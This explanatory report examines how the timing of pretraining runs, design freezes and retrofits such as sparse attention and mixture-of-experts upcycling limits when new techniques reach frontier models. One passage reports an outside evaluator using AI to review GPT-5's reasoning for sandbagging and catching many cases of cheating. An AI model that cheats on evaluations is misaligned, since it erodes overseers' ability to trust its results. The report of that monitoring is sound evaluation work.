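# How the timing of pretraining runs limits when new techniques can enter frontier AI models

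## How a frontier model is built, and where new techniques can enter

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained in stages. The first and usually the longest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large corpus. The result is called a base model. Later stages teach the base model to reason, follow instructions and carry out long tasks with tools as an agent.

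Labs can revise the stages after pretraining at almost any time. But some improvements, especially changes to a model's internal design, can normally be added only when a lab starts training a new base model, and labs start their major runs months or years apart. Part of the delay between a technique's discovery and its use in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) may therefore be a wait for the next run. The length of that wait matters for forecasts of AI progress, particularly once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

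### What pretraining does, and how labs measure it

A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) describes how a developer starts with random weights, feeds the model a sequence of text, and has it assign a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text that actually came next more probable. Large runs repeat this over trillions of tokens.

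Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the words these probabilities:

| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
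| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column, about 2.53. The lower the probability the model assigns to a word, the more that word adds to the loss, and a word assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing. If a better model doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, the average would fall to 2.30. In symbols, for a text with T predicted tokens, the loss is −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | everything before it).

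Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, or about 12.6 for the weaker model and 10 for the better one. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

Loss figures can be compared only when they are measured on the same text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an example. The team's largest model had an average loss of 0.88 late in the first phase of pretraining. The team then changed the mix of training data, and after another eight trillion tokens the loss was 0.98. The loss was higher because the model was predicting different text, not because it had become worse at predicting.

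To compare models, labs therefore use a fixed text that none of the models has trained on. OpenAI uses its own internal code, which a staff member called "a very good held out" on an OpenAI podcast, according to a specialist's notes (*GPT 4.5*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's results on such a text for 13 base models. Comparisons between labs are harder because labs cut text into tokens differently, and that alone changes the score (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

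### From first experiments to release

Leading labs disclose little about their methods, so the fullest accounts come from open projects. The K2 Team documented six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, from the first small experiments to the finished product.

Those experiments matter because pretraining uses most of the computing power, and undoing a bad choice takes a lot more. The team trained small models at three widths to pick a batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its weights. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 3 to 5 percent. Loss on text outside the training data fell by only about 1 percent or less, and at one width it didn't improve. The team halved the flagship's planned batch from 67 million to 34 million tokens based on this fairly thin evidence.

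*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, calls this discipline derisking: "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." Anything can still change at this stage because no large run has started. The Playbook also warns that gains in small models sometimes disappear in big ones, so a new technique must pass several increasingly large tests before a lab will use it in a major run.

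The design freeze is the date after which a lab makes no further changes to the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside it) or training method for a planned pretraining run. Labs do not announce these dates, but staff who built GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model released in February 2025, gave some idea of the lead times in a podcast. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of that podcast, work began about a year before the run. The model and systems teams worked closely together for the last six to nine months before training, and this joint work shaped the architecture. OpenAI probably settled parts of the design well before training began.

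Teams can still change the data and many of the settings after pretraining starts. The K2 Team trained its flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, changing the data mix for the second but keeping the same architecture and optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model whose developers switched data mixes and raised the batch size partway through. Teams can also return to an earlier point in the run. The K2 Team saved a copy of the flagship every 250 steps and went back to an earlier copy 40 times, mostly after sudden jumps in the loss.

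A trained model's architecture is hard to change because the weights have adapted to one arrangement of calculations and may be useless in another. The K2 Team developed a new form of attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to one another, and built it into a 36-billion-parameter model but not into the flagship. To add it to the flagship now, the team would have to pretrain again or attempt a retrofit, which means altering the trained model and training it further until its quality recovers.

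Labs can still make some changes after the freeze. OpenAI's staff recalled launching the GPT-4.5 run with unresolved issues, and some changes they made during the run helped more than they had expected. A lab can also abandon a run and start over, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3, a small model, after one trillion of a planned eleven trillion tokens. A frontier lab would lose far more by doing the same.

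Continued pretraining comes next. It trains a base model further on large amounts of data, and developers call it mid-training when it comes just before post-training. It is much shorter than the main run. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used 17.6 trillion tokens for pretraining and 0.75 trillion for mid-training. The K2 Team's flagship used 1.9 trillion tokens in mid-training. This stage added more reasoning problems and records of agents at work, and it extended the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* needed only 100 billion tokens of training to extend its context window from 4,000 to 64,000. A lab can therefore add new data and some new abilities at this stage without changing the original run.

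One stage can partly substitute for another. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), mid-training a short-context model on 100 billion tokens of long texts brought it within about five points of a purpose-built long-context model on a retrieval test, for texts up to 128,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it trailed by 14 points. The boundaries between stages also depend partly on labeling. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, counts their mid-training as part of post-training.

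Post-training is all the training a base model receives after pretraining. The main methods are fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. The K2 Team trained a separate copy of its flagship model for each of five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. It then merged the copies into one model, which took minutes, looked for remaining weaknesses and fine-tuned the merged model to fix them. The whole process took 13.3 days of training time, excluding pauses. A lab can change any part of this process and run it again on the same base model.

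Safety testing overlaps with these stages and continues until release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 describes how the company built the model, evaluated it and strengthened its safeguards. Outsiders sometimes take part in testing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, an independent evaluation group, examined GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, found that this was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. If results are bad, a lab can do more post-training or add filters, but training a new base model would usually take too long.

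After release, a lab can still make inference changes, which alter how a finished model runs or what tools it has. These changes leave the model's weights as they are or only compress them. The K2 Team published compressed versions of its models, along with add-on components that make text generation up to 2.2 times as fast without changing the output. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave Codex, its coding agent, a way to keep notes when a task exceeds the context window. OpenAI also updated the software Codex uses to operate a computer, and reported that tasks on one benchmark finished 1.9 times as fast as before. That speedup also reflects a more efficient model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the software alone.

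### Releases, run intervals and run lengths

Discussions of how quickly labs "train new models" often run together three different quantities.

One base model can support several releases, so frequent releases don't mean that a lab pretrains a new model each time. Epoch AI's *Models*, a database that ranks models by capability, lists leading OpenAI releases on 5 March, 23 April, 9 July and 3 September 2026, about two months apart. Leading Anthropic models came out on 28 May, 9 June, 24 July and 1 September.

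The run interval is the time between the design freezes of two successive major pretraining runs at one lab. It determines how long a technique might have to wait, and it is the hardest quantity to observe from outside. Loss figures help only in part, because a lab may train new base models to make them cheaper rather than better at prediction. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet the company probably pretrained a new base model in between. GPT-4o, released within that period, used a new way of cutting text into tokens, and a lab rarely makes that change without pretraining a new base model.

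Run length is how long one pretraining run takes. It can differ from the run interval, because a lab with enough chips can start one run before another has finished, and a lab with other priorities can leave a long gap between runs. Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts run length at about three months and the gap between frontier releases, which is also distinct from the run interval, at one to two years.

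Suppose a lab freezes a design every twelve months, training starts immediately and takes three months, and post-training and testing take two more. A technique that is ready the day before a freeze reaches users in five months, while one that is ready the day after takes seventeen. The extra twelve months are waiting time, the time between a technique being proven and the next freeze. The adoption lag is the whole delay from first publication or internal discovery to the release of a frontier model that uses the technique, including the time researchers needed to show that it worked.

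### The argument in four premises

The claim that pretraining schedules hold back progress rests on four premises, each of which could turn out false.

1. A lab can build some techniques into a model only when pretraining starts. Cheap retrofits would count against this: if labs could convert a trained model to a new architecture for a few percent of the original computing cost, with no loss of quality, little would be locked in. So would evidence that the techniques behind most recent progress never needed a new run.

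2. Labs start major pretraining runs seldom. Records of a frontier lab freezing a new design every two or three months would count against this, as would overlapping runs with staggered freezes. Smaller models complicate the count. Poolside tried changes to data, settings and some of the architecture in its second, smaller model soon after the first, so a technique may reach users in a small model well before the flagship has it.

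3. A technique that becomes ready between starts must wait, and this wait is a substantial part of the adoption lag. The case histories of particular techniques could refute this even if runs are rare. Most of the lag might pass before anyone has shown that a technique works at scale, or after the freeze, in training and testing. A lab might also leave a proven technique out of the next run because it seems risky, and a denser schedule of runs would not cure that kind of delay.

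4. Post-training and inference changes face no such wait. Evidence that these changes yield little until a stronger base model arrives would count against this, and so would a habit among labs of holding them back to launch with the next base model.

If the argument holds, its importance depends on how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a common measure for the industry. He regards other methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that pretraining supplies. Mowshowitz objects that the measure leaves out at least half of what matters, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. The two views are partly compatible, since post-training may draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

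Some people also conclude that AI systems doing research could not shorten the wait by thinking faster. Forethought takes up this objection in discussing a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI that has fully automated AI research improves its own software at an accelerating pace. According to the objection, a thousand such systems might find next year's techniques in a week but would still have to wait months for a training run to finish.

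The four premises alone do not support that conclusion, because they establish that a wait exists but not what determines its length. If labs space out their runs because each one needs a year of experiments and engineering, faster researchers could bring the next freeze forward. If the spacing depends on when new chips arrive, they mostly could not. GPT-4.5's developers, for example, planned their run around a large new cluster about two years before the model came out. Run length is a separate constraint, but it can also change. Forethought notes that a lab can use an efficiency gain to shorten a run instead of making a smarter model, and concludes that retraining would slow such an acceleration without stopping it.

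## Which changes need a new pretraining run

The first premise holds that a lab can build some techniques into a model only when pretraining starts. Three questions help to test this for any particular technique:

1. Does the change alter the shape of the weights or the function they compute?
2. Does its benefit arise during pretraining, so that a lab cannot obtain it afterwards?
3. Can a lab apply it to a finished model at a small fraction of the original cost?

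A change to a model's shape or function doesn't have to wait for a new pretraining run if the lab can adapt the finished model with little compute. A benefit that arises only during pretraining is harder to get afterward.

### Why trained weights fit one architecture

Most weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the list of numbers representing each token. The length of that list is the model's width. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used a width of 4,096 for the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and 5,120 for its successor in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). A matrix built for one width cannot process a list of the other length. Widening the older model would have meant adding rows and columns of untrained numbers to its matrices. DeepSeek was also changing much else, and it pretrained the successor from scratch on 45 trillion tokens.

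A change can also break a model without altering the size of any matrix, because the weights were trained for one sequence of calculations. Suppose a tiny model correctly computes 6x by multiplying its input x by 2 and then by 3. If a new step between the two multiplications rescales the intermediate value to 1, the same weights produce 3 for every positive input.

Marin, an open-model project that began at Stanford, also changed a model's architecture partway through a run in 2025. The loss of its 32-billion-parameter model had jumped repeatedly, so after 2.7 trillion tokens the team added QK-norm, which rescales the lists of numbers that attention compares. The existing matrices kept their shapes. The loss rose at once, then recovered within about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the run's 6.4 trillion. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher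 kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other projects, so the switch can't have taken much labor either.

Whether a change needs a new pretraining run therefore depends on how far the old weights are from working in the new architecture, not just on whether the change alters the function the model computes. Marin's old weights were already close to working in the new architecture.

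### Why efficiency gains cannot reach compute already spent

Some techniques let a model learn more from each unit of computing power. One is Muon, an optimizer that many labs now use in place of the older Adam. Adam sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately, while Muon adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the adjustment across the matrix's directions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) cites earlier studies that found Muon about twice as efficient as Adam in pretraining.

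A lab that has just finished a pretraining run with Adam gains nothing from a more efficient optimizer until it trains again, because the finished run has already used its compute at Adam's lower efficiency.

Suppose the finished run used compute C, and a new technique doubles training efficiency. If the lab continues training the model with additional compute X, the result is equivalent to using C + 2X under the old method. A new run with compute X is equivalent to 2X. Continuing with a tenth of the original budget therefore gives 1.2C, while repeating the whole run with the new technique gives 2C.

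In this calculation, continuing always beats starting afresh by C for equal spending. Marin explained its decision not to start again with the slogan "No flop left behind" (a flop is one arithmetic operation), which rests on roughly this reasoning. But the relative advantage shrinks as budgets grow. If the next run has ten times the original compute, continuing gives 21C and starting afresh gives 20C. By starting afresh, the lab gives up about 5 percent and is free to change everything else. The calculation also overstates the benefit of continuing, because it assumes that old and new training simply add up.

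Forethought uses the same accounting in a toy model of AI that improves its own training algorithms. The first training run lasts 100 days, and then half of the compute goes into training the same AI further. Sixty days later, each new operation is worth four of the original ones. But the AI's total effective compute has risen by only 60 percent, because the better algorithms don't increase the value of the training done in the first 100 days.

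### The techniques compared

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The model has a learned list of numbers for each token, so a new tokenizer makes some of the weights useless. Adding tokens takes fairly little compute. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) describes adding more than 80,000 to Google's Gemma 3 12B to adapt it to Ukrainian. After a few GPU hours of training, the model averaged 77.3 on one group of tests, down from 78.2. Replacing the whole tokenizer is harder. The method in *TokAlign++* (2026) recovered 96.5 percent of Llama 3's performance after a switch to Gemma's tokenizer, and *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites evidence that avoiding such losses takes extensive continued pretraining. The team behind Bielik v3, a Polish model, accepted the risk of such losses to get a tokenizer that suited Polish better (*Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer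 Optimization*, 2026). A frontier lab would probably not give up several percent of its flagship model's performance for a better tokenizer.

A model's depth is its number of layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer and uses six of them for each token, plus one more that every token uses. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) lists methods for adding layers to a trained model or splitting its layers into experts, usually followed by more training.

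Attention variants, often used to save memory on long texts, differ widely in how much compute it takes to add them later. One common variant, grouped-query attention, lets several parts of the attention mechanism share stored data, and *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* puts the compute needed to add it later at about 5 percent of that used for pretraining. In post-training, DeepSeek gave V4.1-Flash a shortlist that limits how much of the text some layers search. Sharing stored data between layers, which saves much more memory, was part of the model's design from the start.

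Changing the optimizer doesn't change the shape of the weights or the function the model computes with them, but the finished weights still depend on which optimizer trained them. Qu and colleagues pretrained two small models, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each with both. Each model did slightly better when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. They also tested Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with a version of Adam. Fine-tuning all its weights with Muon gave a score of 57.4 on a math test, compared with 61.7 with Adam. The gap almost vanished when they trained only small add-on matrices. Switching optimizers after pretraining can therefore hurt performance as well as miss most of the new optimizer's benefit.

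Even Muon's benefit in pretraining may not last through fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon gave a lower pretraining loss at every data budget. But with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, offered a better balance between learning new tasks and forgetting old ones when fine-tuned. On one math dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for a 30-million-parameter model and at only 10 for a 600-million-parameter one. It's unclear whether the finding holds at the frontier, because DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was trained with Muon, is more than two thousand times as large as the biggest model in these experiments.

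Reinforcement learning and context extension are already familiar. The remaining techniques need only a line each:

- The data mixture is the proportion of web text, code, mathematics and other material in the training corpus.
- Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.
- Number precision is how many bits the computer uses for each number; coarser numbers make training cheaper.
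- Quantization stores a finished model's numbers more coarsely, to save memory.
- Speculative decoding has a small, fast component draft several tokens, which the main model then checks.
- Tool use gives a model access to software such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

| Technique | Alters the weights' shape or function? | Benefit arises during pretraining? | Adding it to a finished model |
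|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Yes | Partly | Cheap to extend, costly to replace without losing quality |
| Width and depth | Yes | Partly | Possible with further training, often a lot |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Yes | Partly | Possible with further training |
| Attention variants | Yes | Mostly no; the main gain is cheaper use | From very little to several percent of pretraining compute or more |
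| Optimizer | No | Yes | No gain on past compute; a switch can do harm |
| Data mixture | No | Yes | Continued pretraining recovers part of the benefit |
| Multi-token prediction | Adds a component | Partly | Faster generation is cheap to add; the extra training signal is lost |
| Lower precision in training | Barely | Yes | No gain on past compute |
| Context extension | Slightly | No | A modest amount of further training, but earlier choices limit the result |
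| Reinforcement learning | No | No | Possible at any time |
| Quantization | Slightly | No | Cheap |
| Speculative decoding | No | No | Cheap; the lab trains only the drafting component |
| Tool use | No | No | Almost free, though skilled use takes post-training |

A lab can extend a model's context window late in pretraining, but the result depends heavily on decisions made much earlier. Meta's team extended Llama 3's context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps near the end of pretraining, using about 800 billion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) pretrained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data, then gave each the same 10 billion tokens of long-text training. The models differed only in a few design choices already used in well-known model families, such as grouped-query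 attention and QK-norm. Their scores on a long-text benchmark ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

More long-text training didn't close the gap. The worst architecture still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of it than the Llama 3 architecture did after 1 billion. Loss and short-text tests predicted the long-text scores poorly, so a lab may discover an architectural mistake only after it has paid for most of the run. QK-norm was among the choices that hurt long-text performance most, so Marin's fix may have made its model worse at long texts, even though the loss recovered over 10 billion tokens.

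### Changes made during a run

A technique that misses the design freeze may not have to wait for the next run if labs can change the current one partway through. Whether it has to wait depends largely on what they would change.

Meta's team adjusted Llama 3's data mixture several times during pretraining. It added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and reduced the share of data it had come to consider poor. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes similar adjustments for Ling, a 300-billion-parameter model. Llama 3's batch size and learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also changed during the run. But these changes followed a schedule that was part of the frozen design, and the team reported that it never had to intervene to keep training stable. They therefore provide little evidence of how much a lab can improvise.

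The Marin team did improvise while training an earlier 8-billion-parameter model. It moved to different chips, raised the batch size by half and switched to another type of learning-rate schedule. It also tried to rescue the 32-billion-parameter run by changing the optimizer to Muon. This failed, though the team thought it might have needed more time to tune the settings. DeepSeek also saw jumps in the loss while training V4. It dealt with them by choosing each token's experts using slightly older weights, and it set up the training system to do this automatically whenever the loss jumped.

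A change made partway through a run affects only the training that remains, but changing the data can still make a large difference. Marin trained the last sixth of its 32-billion-parameter run twice from the same saved copy. The second time, it used cleaner math data, added educational Python code and shuffled the data more thoroughly. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29 to 43.

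*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way, concluding that fine-tuning cannot fully replace reasoning data in pretraining. The researchers pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. For three of the models, a fifth of the data consisted of reasoning problems with answers. The fourth had none, so the researchers gave it twice as much fine-tuning to try to compensate. It averaged 34.0 on later tests, against 37.3 to 51.0 for the other three.

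This is good evidence against relying on fine-tuning alone. But the experiment didn't test the intermediate option of giving the fourth model a similar 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in continued pretraining. The researchers cite other work that found substantial gains from reasoning data at that stage, mainly in mathematics. Better data probably helps somewhat less when added late, but developers can use it without waiting for a new pretraining run.

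### Faster software and techniques with two benefits

Software that computes the same result faster is the simplest case, because a lab can install it at any time. If it speeds up training, installing it in the middle of a run makes the remaining steps faster.

Some savings come partly from software and partly from architecture, however. In DeepSeek-V4, four parallel streams of information run past each layer, and the chips must keep moving them in and out of memory. For a width of d, the original software moved 20d numbers per token at each layer. Better software could cut this to 14d while computing the same function. To reach 10d, DeepSeek also had to let each layer mix the streams using values from the layer before, instead of waiting for its own. That changes the function, so DeepSeek built it into V4.1-Flash from the start and found almost no loss in quality. An existing model could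 therefore get about three-fifths of the saving, but the rest required a new architecture.

Other techniques have one benefit in training and another in use. Multi-token prediction gives the model more to learn from each text, and the component that makes the extra predictions can later draft tokens for speculative decoding to speed up generation. DeepSeek trained this component with the rest of the model in V3 and V4. For V4.1-Flash, it left the component out of pretraining and afterwards trained a new drafting component with the main model's weights fixed. Faster generation therefore didn't require a new pretraining run. The training benefit could only come from pretraining, and DeepSeek evidently thought it could do without it.

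Changes to numerical precision also differ in whether they need a new pretraining run. Using lower precision during pretraining saves compute only on training the lab has yet to do, but storing numbers at lower precision in the finished model saves memory whenever the lab introduces it. DeepSeek waited until post-training to train V4.1-Flash to store most of its working memory of a text in 4-bit numbers, which nearly halved the space this memory took compared with 8-bit storage.

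### The first premise, corrected

Few techniques are strictly impossible to add late, so the first premise is too absolute. However, a late addition can require further training to fit the technique to the model, and some of the benefit may be lost permanently. Tools and faster software need almost no further training and lose almost none of their benefit. A modest change to attention might take 5 percent of pretraining compute, or four to five days on the same chips if the original run took three months. Further training can't recover the benefit a new optimizer would have had on compute already used. A large redesign such as V4.1-Flash combines many changes, and adapting the old weights to all of them at once could take so much compute that a new pretraining run would be a better use of the chips.

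Whether to add a technique to a trained model also depends on how long the lab would otherwise wait. A lab that plans to freeze its next design in two months has little reason to spend even 5 percent on the old model, while one that expects to wait a year might find it worthwhile. The cost of adding a technique to a trained model ranges from almost nothing to more than the cost of a new run, and labs leave a technique for the next run when adding it sooner would cost more than it is worth.

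## Changing the architecture of an already trained model

The strongest objection to the first premise is that labs can change a trained model's architecture instead of training a new model from scratch. Developers have done this since at least 2018, and in the cases that needed the least additional training, restoring the model's quality took less than 1 percent as many tokens as pretraining. If every useful change needed so little training, few techniques would have to wait for a new pretraining run.

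### How a retrofit works

Most retrofits change attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more that token's value contributes to the result. Large models do this many times in parallel, in units called heads. They store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. On long texts the cache grows large, and reading it slows generation.

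Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, gave it to models that Google had trained without it:

1. They mapped the old weights into the new structure by averaging the matrices that produce keys and values within each group of heads.
2. They chose averaging because it gave the best test scores after further training. Keeping one head's matrix and discarding the others worked less well, and starting with random matrices was worst. The ranking follows how much information from the old weights each method preserves.
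3. They trained the converted model on the original data for another 5 percent of the original steps, so that the other weights could adapt.

The largest model, T5 XXL, had averaged 47.2 on seven language tests. After the retrofit it averaged 47.1, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. Increasing the extra training from 5 to 10 percent gave diminishing returns. The team didn't have the resources to train a grouped-query model of that size from scratch, so it's unknown whether a fresh run would have done better.

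Sometimes a trained model's weights can be converted to a new architecture without changing its output. Latent attention stores one compressed list of numbers per token and rebuilds the keys and values of all heads from it. Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) proved in *TransMLA* that any grouped-query model can be rewritten in this form with a cache of the same size. Suppose two heads share a single number, c, as their key. The latent version stores c and multiplies it by the matrix [1 1] to give each head its key, so the output stays the same. Further training can then change the matrix to, say, [1 0.6], which gives the heads different keys without enlarging the cache.

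Meng and colleagues converted two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them alongside the originals. The converted models fit the training data better and scored higher, especially on math and code. The test was small, and the researchers trained only the layers that produce keys and values.

### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a much larger retrofit that DeepSeek carried out that year. It started from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which used dense attention, meaning that the model compared each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. For a text of L tokens, the number of comparisons grows with L².

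DeepSeek added a small component called an indexer, which gives every earlier token s a score for its relevance to the current token t:

I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

Here q and k are short lists of numbers that the indexer computes for the two tokens, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and w weights each of the indexer's heads. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about one in 64 at the end of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, but it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers, so this takes far less computation than dense attention.

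The further training had two phases. In the first, DeepSeek kept dense attention and trained only the indexer, so that its scores matched the weight that dense attention gave to each earlier token. This took 1,000 steps of 16 texts each, or 2.1 billion tokens. In the second, DeepSeek turned on token selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps of 480 texts each, or 943.7 billion tokens.

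The retrofit used about 946 billion tokens in total, equal to about 6.4 percent of the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens given in a model listing, *DeepSeek V3.1 Base*. DeepSeek had already trained V3 on another 840 billion tokens to make V3.1, mainly to extend its context window. Together, the two rounds used about 12 percent as many tokens as the original pretraining. These percentages are only a rough guide to compute, because the compute needed per token depends on the length of the text and the kind of attention.

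DeepSeek matched the training setup of V3.2-Exp, the first retrofitted model, to that of V3.1-Terminus to isolate the effect of sparse attention, then compared the two on 14 benchmarks. On the 13 with percentage scores, the average fell by about 0.1 points. V3.2-Exp averaged about a point lower on tests without tools and slightly less than a point higher on tests with them. Its largest loss was on a math contest, where its score fell from 86.1 to 83.6. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*, the gaps disappeared when the models used similar numbers of tokens. On an independent test of reasoning over long texts, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus.

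In this comparison, V3.2-Exp had also trained on 946 billion more tokens than the old model, which might have hidden a small drop in performance from sparse attention. DeepSeek could have checked by giving the old model the same extra training with dense attention.

The savings let DeepSeek (2025) cut its prices by more than half on the day of release. Sparse attention also made the later reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model generates long chains of reasoning during that stage. Post-training V3.2 cost more than 10 percent as much as pretraining, so it probably cost more than the retrofit.

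*GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes the same retrofit with far less training. The team first used 28.5 trillion tokens to pretrain and mid-train a 744-billion-parameter model with dense attention. It then trained the indexer for 1,000 steps and the whole model on another 20 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek used in its second phase. The retrofit took less than 0.1 percent of the model's total tokens.

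The sparse version did better on two of four long-text tests, tied on one and scored 3.3 points lower on the fourth. The team then fine-tuned both versions on the same data and found no difference in loss or benchmark results. These results are better evidence that the retrofit itself did little harm than DeepSeek's comparison is, because the sparse version had so little extra training. They also suggest that DeepSeek may have trained for much longer than it needed to.

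The GLM-5 team calls sparse attention of this kind "lossless by construction", which is too strong. In an experiment on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training only the indexer lowered the score on RULER, a long-text benchmark, from 79.2 to 71.4 at a text length of 128,000 tokens. Training on another 150 billion tokens brought the score to within 0.4 points of the original.

### Retrofits compared with a fresh start

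It is easier for a converted model to match the original than to match a new model trained with the new design from the start. Few teams have paid to both convert an old model and train a new one, but OpenAI did in 2019 with OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained one neural network, OpenAI Five, over ten months while its architecture, its inputs and the game kept changing. The team called its retrofits "surgery" and required the new network to choose actions with the same probabilities as the old one. It could achieve this exactly when it added inputs or widened layers, and approximately for some other changes. The team performed more than twenty surgeries and made many unsuccessful attempts. One update to the game came eight days before OpenAI Five beat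 the world champions, far too late to train a new network.

The team then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun used about 20 percent as much compute and won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training it, while OpenAI Five had leveled off at a lower skill level. Surgery had therefore saved time but produced a weaker agent.

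The team couldn't have started with Rerun, because they spent ten months finding the design it used. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months, at two months per run. That is probably too high, since they would have made fewer changes if each one required a restart, and the start and end dates they give for Rerun are less than four weeks apart. OpenAI Five had also trained on older versions of the game and with different settings, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost skill was due to changes in architecture. But it suggests that a lab could retrofit a model repeatedly, see no loss at any step, and still end up with a weaker model than a fresh run would produce.

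Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, compared the two approaches for mixture-of-experts models. They started with ordinary models, which use all their weights for every token. In half of the layers, they replaced the main block of weights with identical copies of it, typically 32, called experts. They also added a router, a small, randomly initialized network that matches tokens with experts. Quality fell at first, then rose as the copies learned to do different things.

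Raising an image model's score by one percentage point took 58 percent more training with the old architecture but only 13 percent more after upcycling. Upcycled language models beat the originals by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, after about 50 percent more training.

A mixture-of-experts language model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled model after using about 120 percent of the original model's compute. In the previous section's simple calculation, a fresh run with the same new compute never catches up. The fresh run caught up here partly because its experts could develop differently from the beginning and because it trained with a higher learning rate. Upcycling is therefore the better choice when a lab has less compute available than it used on the original model. Labs often give their next flagship several times as much compute as the last, and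 this experiment suggests that training from scratch is better at that scale.

*OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open mixture-of-experts model, reached a similar conclusion. Its developers upcycled a one-billion-parameter model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, trained it on 610 billion more and compared it with a model trained from scratch. They then decided against upcycling for their main model. An upcycled model inherits many of the old model's settings. Developers can add something like QK-norm later, but they can't change the random weights the old model started from. Other developers did use upcycling, including those of Qwen2 and reportedly Mixtral.

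### Conversions to latent and linear attention

Some retrofits discard information to shrink the cache further. In *Towards Economical Inference*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) converted standard models to a compressed form of latent attention. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, and latent attention can't compress the rotated parts efficiently. They kept the rotation only where it affected attention most and compressed the rest by replacing large matrices with products of smaller ones.

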